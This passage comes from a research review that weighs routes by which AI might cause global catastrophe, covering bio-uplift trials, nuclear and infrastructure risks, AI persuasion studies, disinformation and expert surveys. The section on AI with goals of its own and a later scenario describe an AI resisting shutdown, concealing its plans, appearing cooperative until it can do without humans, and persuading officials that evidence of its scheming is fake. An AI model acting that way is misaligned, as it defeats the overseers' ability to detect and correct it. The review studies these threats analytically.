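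*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when people worked only at a computer. Its 57 participants answered difficult biology questions or solved programming problems, with up to 13 hours for some tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

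The two results are compatible, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching. The models also made frequent mistakes in one of the core tasks, which a beginner may not recognise. A trained biologist would spot more of them and ask better questions. If AI mainly helps people who already have some skill, a trial with novices will underestimate the danger from the people most likely to succeed.

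Even a participant who completed every task would have been far from causing a pandemic. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some procedures, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. History also suggests that these practical obstacles are serious. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, but its attempts to kill people with biological agents failed. It later killed more than a dozen people in the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent.

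Most of the evidence on how large an outbreak could get, and how well defences would work, comes from natural disease. COVID-19 showed that a new virus could kill millions. It reached almost every country within months and most governments could not contain it, but scientists had vaccines within a year. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND exercises on a "viral uplift" scenario, which produced proposals for better biological surveillance and early warning. Such measures would help against any outbreak, whether or not AI contributed to it.

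Vermeer's team thought that people or AI could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle to extinction was isolated communities, since people would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening. To kill them too, an AI would have to keep operating and find them after most of the people who run power stations and data centres had died. According to the Sociable, the RAND report could neither determine whether this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

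### Nuclear escalation

AI could lead to deaths on a global scale without any new weapon if it contributed to a decision to use existing nuclear weapons. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads, and climate models suggest that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could cause famines that kill billions.

RAND's report considers three ways AI could lead to deaths on a global scale. A government could deliberately use AI to help make decisions about nuclear weapons. AI could mislead the people in charge with political messages that make a strike seem necessary, or with false technical data. Or it could gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems at a future time when safeguards are weak.

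False technical data has already come close to causing a disaster without AI. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that a real attack would begin with so few and correctly reported a false alarm. An officer today could also check other sources, but an AI that could falsify several of those sources so that they agreed would remove much of what the officer relies on.

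AI could weaken another safeguard, the time leaders have to verify a warning and decide how to respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cites research by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on how military uses of AI could shorten this time. An accident could then happen even without a hostile AI. Two governments could each adopt faster systems because they fear the other will, and both could end up with too few minutes to recognise a mistake.

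Even so, Vermeer's team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The warheads could not hit everyone directly, and there are too few to contaminate all the world's farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. These findings give reason to expect survivors, but they don't rule out a very large number of deaths. The team's report treats both deception of officials and unauthorised control as serious risks, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's response, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025).

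### Attacks on infrastructure

Electricity, water, transport, hospitals and payments depend on one another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes two ways a failure could become widespread. Several services may fail together because they share a weakness, such as the same software, or one service's failure may cause the next to fail. Damage is hardest to contain when later failures make it harder to repair earlier ones. For example, engineers trying to restore power may need to coordinate by telephone when the telephone network has lost power too.

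Human attackers have demonstrated several of these steps. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In 2017 the malicious program NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. These attacks show that intruders can get into important systems and that harm can spread far beyond the original target. They also show that victims can recover. Ukrainian engineers restored the power within hours, partly by operating equipment by hand, and the shipping company Maersk, which was hit by NotPetya, rebuilt most of its network in about ten days.

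An attack like this could kill a million people only if it kept food, clean water or medical care from a very large population for weeks while engineers tried to restore them. AI could make that more feasible by finding weaknesses in many systems and exploiting them faster than people can respond. It can also help defenders find and repair the same weaknesses. Which side gains more depends on how well each uses AI and on routine matters such as how quickly a water company installs updates.

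Greater reliance on AI could make recovery harder. Suppose a country runs its power grid with an AI system and no longer employs enough people who could run the grid without it. If an attacker takes over that system, the operators can switch it off, but that may cause the blackout they want to prevent. The paper recommends independent fallback systems and staff who still know how to use them. Ukraine had essentially both in 2015.

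None of this would come close to causing extinction. Hundreds of millions of people grow much of their own food, and some already live with little or no electricity. An attack on infrastructure could contribute to an existential catastrophe by leaving people less able to deal with a pandemic or a war, but it would not cause one on its own.

### Automated war

Wars have killed tens of millions of people without AI. Automation could change how a war starts and whether anyone can stop it. If both sides let AI systems identify threats and respond, each system reacts to the other's actions as well as to human intentions. A patrol that strays across a border may lead one side's system to move missiles forward. The other side's system may then classify this as preparation for an attack, even though neither government wants a war.

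Keeping a person in charge of the final decision does not necessarily prevent this, because that person may have no time to check what they see. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew, under pressure and with only minutes to decide, believed it was descending towards them.

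The incident did not lead to a wider war. There is plenty of historical evidence that military systems and their operators make mistakes, but very little public evidence about how two highly automated forces would behave towards each other in a crisis. The argument that mistakes by such forces would escalate is plausible, but so far it rests mainly on reasoning about speed and incentives. Governments could also interrupt escalation by agreeing on direct lines of communication or forbidding automatic retaliation.

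A war usually ends when one side gives up, long before everyone on that side is dead, so a billion deaths would probably require nuclear weapons or the collapse of food supplies. Extinction would require weapons that kept searching for people after the states that built them no longer existed, and something would have to supply, repair and direct those weapons.

### A system with goals of its own

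In the routes discussed so far, people may or may not intend the harm. The danger could also come from an AI system itself if it seized power, which it could do without hating anyone. Money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a system that plans well might seek them without being instructed to and resist people who could switch it off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* emphasises that not every capable system has to behave this way.

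Vermeer's team identified four things an AI would need to cause extinction by any of the means they studied: extinction as an objective, control over important physical systems, the ability to conceal what it was doing and persuade people to help it, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

The evidence that AI could meet these requirements is much stronger for some than for others. Researchers have shown that training can produce behaviour that developers did not intend, but not that it produces a system determined to kill everyone. Companies already connect AI to software tools and let it carry out sequences of actions, which gives it some access. Vermeer writes that developers have observed a capacity for scheming and deception in AI. The evidence is weakest for independence from people, because no AI system today can run the mines, power stations and chip factories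 it depends on.

This dependence is a barrier, but it may only delay the danger. A system that killed its maintainers before machines could replace them would soon stop working, so one that planned ahead would have a reason to keep people alive until then. It might look useful and cooperative in the meantime. Deaths on a global scale would then come after people had lost the ability to prevent them.

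A common objection is that operators could switch the system off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that this works well when a model runs on known machines and nobody depends on it. But an operator has to recognise the danger in time, find every running copy and have the authority to stop them all. Switching off the original system also doesn't undo what people or other programs have already done with its output. Shutdown could fail for these reasons, but it won't necessarily, because operators can limit where a system runs and practise stopping it.

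### Whether the barriers would hold

Sceptics argue that too many independent obstacles stand in the way of a global disaster. A person with a dangerous idea still needs skill and materials, officials may notice the preparations, and engineers and doctors start responding as soon as the harm appears. Extinction would be harder still, because people live almost everywhere and isolate themselves when threatened. Vermeer concludes that none of his extinction scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be "immensely challenging to carry out".

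However, his team found one scenario that came close to refuting their hypothesis. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide and remain in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the mass of plastic the world produces each year, would be enough to make the Earth uninhabitable. As the Sociable reports, RAND called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but found it unclear what AI would contribute, since people could in principle do this without it.

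Detection is the strongest barrier here. In 2018 scientists reported that someone was releasing CFC-11, a banned refrigerant, after air measurements showed emissions about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than expected. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The amount of gas in the RAND scenario is more than 10,000 times as large. Air measurements would not reveal gas still in storage, but the factories, energy and raw materials needed to make it would be difficult to hide from every government for years.

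The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND asked the wrong question, because an advanced AI could use methods other than the three RAND examined and could take control without first killing everyone. The Observatory cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and was followed by the surrender of the Netherlands, a country of nine million. By that measure, an attacker needed to kill only about 0.01% of the population to take control. Once an AI controlled the world, it could cause extinction by any means and at any speed.

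The figure is too low because it leaves out the soldiers and civilians killed in the five days of fighting before the surrender. More importantly, the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could keep bombing their cities. An AI would need comparable power over people before a demonstration could make them give up. A commenter on the post also objected that the observatory had changed the standard, since RAND had deliberately studied only techniques that could cause extinction.

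Still, the observatory is right that killing and conquering are separate problems. The survivors in RAND's scenarios matter because they can hide, organise and rebuild, which they might not be able to do if an AI kept permanent control. RAND's argument that extinction requires an actor who intends it is also less reassuring in this case, because the AI could kill people to stop them interfering with some other goal.

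The most important disagreement is about whether the barriers are independent. An ordinary attacker may be a good chemist but a poor liar, or may have money but no access to a laboratory. A much more capable AI could have all the relevant abilities. If it could impersonate officials convincingly, it could obtain access, delay the alarm and mislead the people in charge of the response. Five barriers would then provide less protection than their number suggests, because the same ability would defeat several of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that safeguards may share hidden weaknesses, so analysts have to investigate whether they are independent and can't infer it from their number.

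This reply is convincing about barriers that depend on human judgement, such as an official's approval or an officer's suspicion. It is less convincing about distance, construction time and the number of places where people live, which intelligence cannot eliminate. Defenders would also have AI, which they could use to check identities, watch for outbreaks and detect unusual network activity. How much that helps depends on whether their systems are nearly as capable as the attacker's and remain under human control.

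Physical barriers also give people time, but this helps only if people can still act. An AI system that runs secretly in a few data centres and needs humans to maintain it can lose control at any point during a plan that takes years. If the system already controls the factories and the armed forces, a delay of years does little to hinder it.

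## Could false information and mass persuasion cause permanent harm?

Physical barriers give people time to respond, but they can use it only if they notice the danger and agree on what to do. Both depend on the information environment, meaning the media, institutions and habits through which a society learns what is true and corrects its errors. People who fear that AI will damage this environment make three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

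Some people claim that false information does large direct harm. In early 2020 hundreds of Iranians died after drinking methanol, many of them because of a rumour that alcohol protected against COVID-19. To show that AI would cause such deaths on a much larger scale, researchers would have to trace deaths to particular false beliefs and estimate how many of the victims would have believed the same thing without AI.

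Another claim is that false information is a risk factor, meaning it makes other catastrophes more likely or harder to survive. Around 2000 the South African government under Thabo Mbeki doubted that HIV causes AIDS and delayed drug treatment. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths. In this case, a false belief made an existing epidemic deadlier. Researchers could test this claim by comparing how societies with better and worse information environments cope with the same shock, after allowing for differences in wealth and quality of government.

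The most extreme claim is that false information could permanently destroy a society's ability to correct its errors. Only this outcome would be existential by itself. Supporting this claim requires evidence that courts, scientists, journalists and everyday experience would all stop exposing mistakes, and that nobody could ever rebuild what was lost. South Africa is a counterexample, because it remained able to correct its errors even after one about HIV killed hundreds of thousands of people. Activists sued the government, the Constitutional Court ordered it in 2002 to provide a drug that protects newborns from infection, and the country later built the world's largest HIV treatment programme.

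### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risk, which helps explain how harms of this size might still end in an existential outcome. She illustrates the decisive hypothesis with a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent system, told to make as many paperclips as possible, takes over the world's factories, power and computers. A single cause affects every part of society, and each gain makes the system harder to stop.

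Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions interact and weaken society until some trigger causes a permanent collapse. A healthier society might have survived the same trigger. Kasirzadeh compares this with greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly. Her hypothesis differs from the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where people can permanently lose their influence without any collapse.

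She illustrates it with a thought experiment set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, AI assistants produce propaganda tailored to each person and adjust it according to how that person responds. Fakes are so common that rational public debate is almost impossible, and people cannot be sure that a message from a friend is real. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens, who begin to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

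Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people so divided that governments struggle to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail under conditions they were not built for. Each government is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse irreversibly.

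In this story, false information worsens people's response to a blackout that had another cause, so the scenario mainly illustrates the claim that false information is a risk factor.

### Whether small harms add up

The accumulative hypothesis depends on a threshold beyond which society can no longer absorb another shock. Kasirzadeh lists what could help to set this threshold, including historical precedents, expert consensus and continuous monitoring, but leaves its value to later research. Without a value for it, an observer cannot tell whether a country is approaching collapse or going through a difficult period from which it can recover.

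It also depends on how fast societies recover and on whether the harms reinforce each other. A simple model shows how these three things are connected. Let D be the accumulated damage to a society, on a scale where 0 is none and 100 is total. Each year AI adds a points of new damage, people repair a share r of the existing damage, and the existing damage causes more damage at a rate b, for example because distrustful people are easier to turn against one another. Then

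D next year = D + a + bD − rD

If b is smaller than r, the damage levels off at a / (r − b). If not, it keeps growing. Suppose that a is 2 points and r is 10%, with no damage at the start:

| Reinforcement (b) | What happens to the damage |
|---|---|
| none | levels off at 20 |
| 5% | levels off at 40 |
| 12% | never levels off, and reaches 100 after about 35 years |

Every row adds 2 points of new harm a year, but the outcomes range from moderate damage to collapse. If a society collapses at 30 points, reinforcement of 5% is enough to destroy it. These numbers are all invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to model the feedback and test those models against historical data and experiments.

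The repair rate need not stay constant either. Visible damage often prompts people to act, as when a banking crisis leads to stricter rules, and r then rises as the damage grows. But people must notice damage and agree on its cause before they can repair it. False information and mass persuasion could make both harder, which would lower the repair rate for every other kind of harm. This is the best reason to treat them differently from a harm such as unemployment.

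Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis becomes a global one. The pandemic supports only half of her argument, because the virus spread everywhere but so did the vaccines, and countries recovered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that a recovery need not reproduce today's institutions or technologies. Survivors would only need enough capacity for a viable future. Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario ends with the world in chaos and does not explain why people would fail to rebuild over the following centuries.

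She concludes that there is "no inherent reason" to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. This is a fair complaint about where researchers have put their effort, but it doesn't mean the accumulative hypothesis is likely, since both could be very improbable.

### How persuasive AI is

Manipulation is easier to study than the other harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario, because researchers can let people talk to a chatbot and measure whether their opinions change. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), a study in Science led by Kobi Hackenburg, tested 19 AI models this way on almost 77,000 people. The models were most persuasive when they packed their messages with information, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), by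 Lin and colleagues, found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. The shifts were about ten points in Canada and Poland.

Neither result shows whether AI is more persuasive than people who are skilled at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

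The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Opinion shift compared with the control group | AI's additional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
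| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The coached debaters lost to the AI even after spending eight hours with a tool that let them practise against it and see what it would have written in their place. But when the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, roughly 55 words every minute and a half, its lead disappeared. Normally it wrote almost 300 words at once and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under those limits. The AI apparently won by supplying more material, and the results show no sign of a psychological technique that people cannot resist.

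Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate. Whether people end up better or worse informed therefore depends heavily on the companies that train the models and the campaigns that instruct them.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, participants gave an average of 21 pence more after talking to the AI and about 7 pence more after talking to the canvassers.

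Most of these persuasive effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, and 2,782 of them rated the same positions. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

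A single conversation with a chatbot is therefore unlikely to change most people's politics permanently. A two-point effect after ten months could still matter in a close election if a campaign reached enough voters. People who talk to an AI assistant every day will have many conversations, and nobody yet knows whether repetition would sustain or increase the effect. The participants in the experiments had also agreed to take part and were paid for their time, whereas a campaign that contacts voters uninvited cannot count on 14 minutes of their attention.

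### Coordinated AI accounts

A campaign can also influence people by making an opinion look popular, without arguing with them. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes swarms of AI-controlled accounts that could do this. The accounts have persistent identities and memories, and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. They also adapt to responses in real time, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the idea to African countries, distinguishes swarms from older botnets and from sets of invented personas directed by human operators.

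Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions to what those around them seem to think, often more than to evidence. If one operator runs thousands of accounts in different communities that appear to reach the same view independently, a reader will treat them as thousands of separate judgements. The same accounts could harass a journalist or an election official until that person withdraws from public life. They could also spread doubt about courts and electoral commissions until voters accept "emergency" measures such as a postponed election.

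In the paper, these pathways depend on how platforms, media and governments respond. People may move to smaller communities or rely more on verified news outlets, and platforms have a commercial reason to intervene before their users leave. The paper also cites evidence that such operations can fail. During the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues respond that human operators were expensive and slow, and that AI removes these limits. But the Russian campaign also failed to reach most users, and cheaper posts do not by themselves bring a larger audience, so swarms would also have to be better at winning followers.

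Influence operations still seem to be mostly led by humans. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published the stories, which gave the operatives access to those outlets' existing readers.

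### The American midterms of 2026

The American elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-made advertisements. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified nearly 300 such advertisements. Campaigns and their supporters spent more than $187 million on them, up from about $50,000 in 2024. One video falsely showed the Democratic candidate James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon.

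KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money spent on these ads supported Republicans, many of whom lost. In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico won his Senate race. Strategists from both parties told KPBS that the ads were neither decisive nor memorable, partly because many were absurd. Foreign campaigns did no better. Graphika, an analysis firm cited by CNA, found that three China-linked groups of accounts got most of their attention from within their own circles.

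The defeats are weak evidence about the advertisements' effect, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have fared without them. The Democrats won by a landslide, as many polls had predicted, and nobody could have seen from the result whether an advertisement had gained a losing candidate one percentage point. The strategists were giving their own judgement when they said the advertisements "didn't sway voters", and had not measured the effect.

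Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that its staff find AI advertisements by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for AI visuals themselves, and that their total is an undercount. They are most likely to miss advertisements that carry no disclaimer and look real. If those advertisements are also the most persuasive, the known examples make AI advertising seem less persuasive than it is.

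The election is therefore evidence against predictions that AI fakes would immediately overwhelm American democracy. It is much weaker evidence about effects of one or two percentage points, or about later elections in which the fakes are harder to recognise. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told KPBS that by 2028 voters "will not be able to tell the difference".

### Are the fears exaggerated?

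Sceptics argue that supply was never the main limit on the influence of false information. The internet already contained far more of it than anyone could read, and most people see little of it because they aren't looking for it. Those who do see a lot often seek it out because it fits what they already think. If the limits are people's attention and demand, a tool that produces a thousand times as many false stories changes very little.

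Field evidence mostly supports them. Besides the Russian campaign of 2016, Hackenburg and colleagues cite an analysis of 59 randomised experiments in which political advertisements had small effects regardless of the message, the sender or the audience, and accept that how many people see a message usually matters more for mass persuasion than how persuasive it is.

Chatbots weaken this argument because people seek them out. Hundreds of millions of people talk to one every week, sometimes about politics, so whoever controls the chatbot does not have to compete for their attention. The danger then comes less from anonymous propagandists than from the companies that decide which positions their models will defend, or from governments that can pressure those companies. For now, the effect may be helpful. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, found that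 popular chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, although most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, including some they had made.

People who take the danger seriously also reply that field studies measure the wrong thing. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports experts' concern that voters will doubt real material as well as believe fakes. A politician caught on a genuine recording can then call it a deepfake. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may even welcome exposure, because news of the manipulation also spreads confusion.

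Randomised studies of false information compare people who saw a message with people who did not, so they cannot detect a loss of trust that affects both groups equally. Suppose a forger passes counterfeit banknotes in a town, and shopkeepers respond by refusing all banknotes. Residents who received a counterfeit will have the same trouble buying bread as residents who did not, so a researcher who compares the two groups may conclude that the counterfeits had no effect.

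This criticism of the studies is sound, but it isn't evidence that AI is causing trust to collapse. KPBS cites a survey in which 61% of Americans worried that deepfakes had affected the election. That shows the fear is widespread even where nobody has found an effect, but not that these people have stopped believing accurate news. Longer records are also hard to interpret. In Gallup's surveys, Americans' trust in the mass media fell from about 70% in the 1970s to about a third in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Schroeder and colleagues describe AI as accelerating an older decline and name domestic politicians among the main sources of disinformation. If trust keeps falling, it will be difficult to separate AI's contribution from that of politicians, and anyone who blames AI should say in advance what evidence would prove them wrong.

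### From exposure to institutional damage

Harm from false information is hard to measure because a false message damages an institution only after several steps. People have to see the message and believe it. Enough people, or the right people, then have to act on that belief in ways that weaken a court, an election office or a health service. Researchers usually measure one of these steps, and a large number for one step is weak evidence that the next one happened.

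The $187 million spent on AI-made advertisements measures attempted exposure, not how many people watched or what they thought. KPBS interviewed a programmer in Dallas who knew he had seen such advertisements but remembered only that they looked fake. Belief is easier to measure in an experiment, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of a change can disappear within a year. They also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so a campaign could change many opinions but hardly any votes.

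Institutional damage is the hardest of the links to measure, partly because it is not proportional to the number of people misled. In Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Larry Norden of the Brennan Center says that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation. A million people who vaguely doubt a vote count may do nothing about it, while fifty who are certain of fraud can frighten an experienced official into resigning. An experiment that reports the average change in opinion would miss those fifty, so the size of the average effect does not establish whether institutions are safe or in danger.

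Another problem with surveys of trust is that less trust is sometimes an improvement. People might believe 80% of the true stories they read and 30% of the false ones. If they became more sceptical and believed 60% of the true stories and 10% of the false ones, they would trust the news less but distinguish truth from falsehood as well as before. If they believed 60% of the true stories and still believed 30% of the false ones, their judgement would be worse. A survey that measures only trust in the news could record the same decline in both cases. To measure damage to the information environment, researchers would need to test repeatedly whether people place their trust in sources that deserve it.

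Researchers would also need to watch the institutions that correct errors. For instance, they could record how long a false official statistic survives before someone exposes it, and whether the responsible office then withdraws it. Such records could reveal a slow decline that no single election would show. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes a meeting of researchers and policy experts held days before the midterms, and says that fundamental questions about the technology's reliability and effectiveness remain open.

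### Could the damage be permanent?

Even a good measure of decline would not show that the decline is permanent. The Soviet Union suppressed genetics in 1948 in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin supported. Teachers taught false biology for years, and scientists who objected lost their posts. Soviet biologists were able to rebuild the field after the mid-1960s because Lysenko's theories did not work in practice, older scientists remembered what they had learned, and geneticists in other countries had continued their work.

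AI could weaken some of these sources of correction. If people everywhere relied on a few AI systems for information, no foreign critics would be left to correct those systems' errors. Memory could also become less reliable if fabricated text entered AI training data. Schroeder and colleagues cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers and seems to be aimed at the programs that collect training data. Developers can filter out such material, however, and books and dated archives that predate it still exist. Somebody would have to corrupt or destroy nearly all of them to make an error permanent.

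Of the things that correct false beliefs, practical failure is the hardest to remove. A false theory of disease leaves patients ill, however many accounts endorse it. Errors about who won an election or which side started a war are not corrected so reliably. Lasting falsehood is therefore more plausible in politics than in science, particularly if someone in power benefits from it and can punish those who object. False information would then be a route to a tyranny that nobody can remove, because of the regime's control over its subjects.

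Temporary confusion could also contribute to an existential outcome at the wrong time. Suppose engineers find evidence that a widely used AI system is secretly acting against its operators, while people can still shut it down. The system, or a company that profits from it, persuades enough officials that the evidence is fake. The officials might change their minds within a few months, as most of the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments seem to have done, but by then people might be unable to shut the system down, and humanity might never recover. This scenario requires a dangerous AI as well as a false belief, so its probability cannot exceed the probability that such an AI exists.

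## Do experts agree on which outcome is most likely?

Researchers who study the dangers of AI do not agree on which of these outcomes is most likely. Two teams asked groups of them, in 2020 and 2025, and both times the leading answers were nearly tied. Some of the split reflects real disagreement about AI. The rest comes from how the teams categorised the outcomes and measured harm, since these choices can change which outcome ranks first even when the researchers' views stay the same.

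### AI safety researchers in 2020

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports answers from August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. The survey was sent to 135 researchers who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had led to an existential outcome and then estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have caused it, with a sixth option for everything else.

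| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | one AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking AI | training accidentally produces many systems that seek influence, and humans die out or lose all control over the future |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some control |
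| War | AI makes a war between humans possible or worse, and people's weapons cause the catastrophe |
| Misuse | somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe outside such a war |

The scenarios about influence and measurable goals come from a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the problem of measurable goals with a robot police officer told to reduce the crime rate. The robot might make crimes harder to report and then deceive anyone who could correct it.

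For each of the five scenarios, the median answer was between 10 and 12.5%, and the mean was between 15 and 18%. "Other scenarios" came out highest, with a median of 20% and a mean of 25%. Although the averages for the five scenarios were similar, hardly any researchers thought the scenarios about equally likely. Nearly two thirds gave three or more scenarios a probability of 10% or less, and every scenario received 70% or more from at least one researcher.

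The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the answers, was between 15 and 31 percentage points for the six options. For "Superintelligence" the middle half ran from 5 to 20%, so even within it some researchers thought this scenario four times as likely as others did. On average, an answer lay between 9 and 18 points from the mean, depending on the option. Clarke and colleagues calculate that this distance would have been about 28 points if the respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option. Full agreement would have given 0, so the researchers were between about one third and two thirds of the way from full agreement to that even split. They were also unsure of their own answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (a random choice) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

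The averages were similar partly because strong opinions cancelled out. Another possible reason is that people who divide probability among listed options tend to favour equal shares. An equal share of six options is 16.7%, and the means for all five scenarios are within two percentage points of that. This tendency cannot be the whole explanation, because so many respondents gave several scenarios very low probabilities, but it could have moved uncertain respondents' answers closer to equal shares.

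The lack of a clear favorite is also partly a result of how the list divided the scenarios. The scenarios about superintelligence, influence and measurable goals all involve AI systems with the wrong goals gaining control of the future, and the median respondent gave these three a total of 50%. (This is more than the sum of the three medians, because medians do not add up as means do.) If Clarke and colleagues had offered "misaligned AI gains control" as a single option beside war and misuse, it would easily have been rated the most likely.

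Alexander, who had seen the unpublished full results, noticed that respondents worried slightly more about the dangers closest to their own work. People in government and policy worried more about war and misuse, while technical researchers worried more about AI that optimises for the wrong thing. He put the difference at roughly 15% against 10%. He was surprised that war and misuse did not rank highest, because people could destroy the world with weaker AI before anyone builds a superintelligence. Of the respondents, 69% said they had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field, and Clarke and colleagues suggest that they may have come to expect something else to happen first.

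Not everyone had the same set of outcomes in mind. In the discussion under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the organisers defined the event as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. That includes a nuclear war in a world without advanced AI, if a well-designed AI would have prevented it. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count such cases, and the organisers agreed that the survey should have explained this. They also acknowledged that the scenarios overlap.

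The high figure for "other scenarios" may still be too low. Psychologists have found that people shown a list of reasons why a car might not start underestimate how many reasons the list leaves out. Most of the "other" scenarios respondents described had no public write-up in 2020. Since then, researchers have published detailed accounts of some routes the survey's list covered poorly or not at all, including gradual disempowerment and Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. Researchers answering the same questions today would also have six more years of evidence about AI.

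Everyone in the sample had also chosen to work on these dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed a broader group of AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were the least concerned about catastrophic risk. It reported that there were still no data on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

### The Delphi study of 2025

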